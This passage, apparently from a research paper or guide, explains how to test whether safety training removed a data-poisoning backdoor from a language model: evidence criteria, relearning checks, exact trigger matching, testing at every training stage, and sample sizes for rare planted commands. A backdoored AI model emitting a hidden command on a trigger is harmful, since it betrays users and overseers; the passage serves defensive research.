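A team that knows the trigger can make a fairly strong case that safety training removed a backdoor. It needs to show four things:

- The backdoor worked before the safety training, in a format the model already understood. Otherwise there may have been nothing to remove.
- After the training, the trigger produces the target behaviour no more often than it does in an unpoisoned model that had the same training.
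- The test used enough prompts to put a useful upper limit on the remaining success rate.
- The result holds after every later training stage, up to the model that users receive.

This supports a claim about one model, but to claim that a training method removes such backdoors in general, researchers need to test several models trained with different seeds.

The backdoor might also be suppressed but easy to bring back. One way to check is to fine-tune both the treated model and a clean one on a few poisoned examples. If the treated model relearns the behaviour much faster, some of the backdoor probably remained. Sanderson and colleagues tried to revive a backdoor after clean DPO and failed, which is modest evidence that DPO removed it.

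A team that doesn't know the trigger can't show that a backdoor is gone. It can report only which tests it ran and that they found nothing. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a specialised training method that improved removal without using the trigger. The researchers who evaluated such a method could check the result because they knew what had been planted, but a developer applying it to an unknown backdoor couldn't.

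Testing a model at only one stage is a common mistake. The command-line backdoors mostly stayed hidden until SFT, so a team that tested only the base models would have missed most of their effect.

Using the wrong trigger is just as misleading. If the planted documents contain the phrase "marble otter lantern", but the tester leaves out a word or puts the phrase where the model never reads it, the backdoor may not activate, and safety training will then appear to have worked. The tester should copy the trigger exactly from the planted text and try it in several positions and formats. If the documents contain a family of triggers, such as different file paths, the test should also include new members of that family. Running the test on a poisoned model known to respond to its trigger is a good way to check the test itself.

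Finally, a small test can miss a backdoor with a low attack success rate. After the smallest dose in the 4B command-line experiments, the finished assistant produced the planted command in about 0.07% of its answers to triggered prompts. A test of 100 such prompts, with one answer each, would have a 93% chance of never seeing the command. But in a million triggered requests, the assistant would produce it about 700 times.
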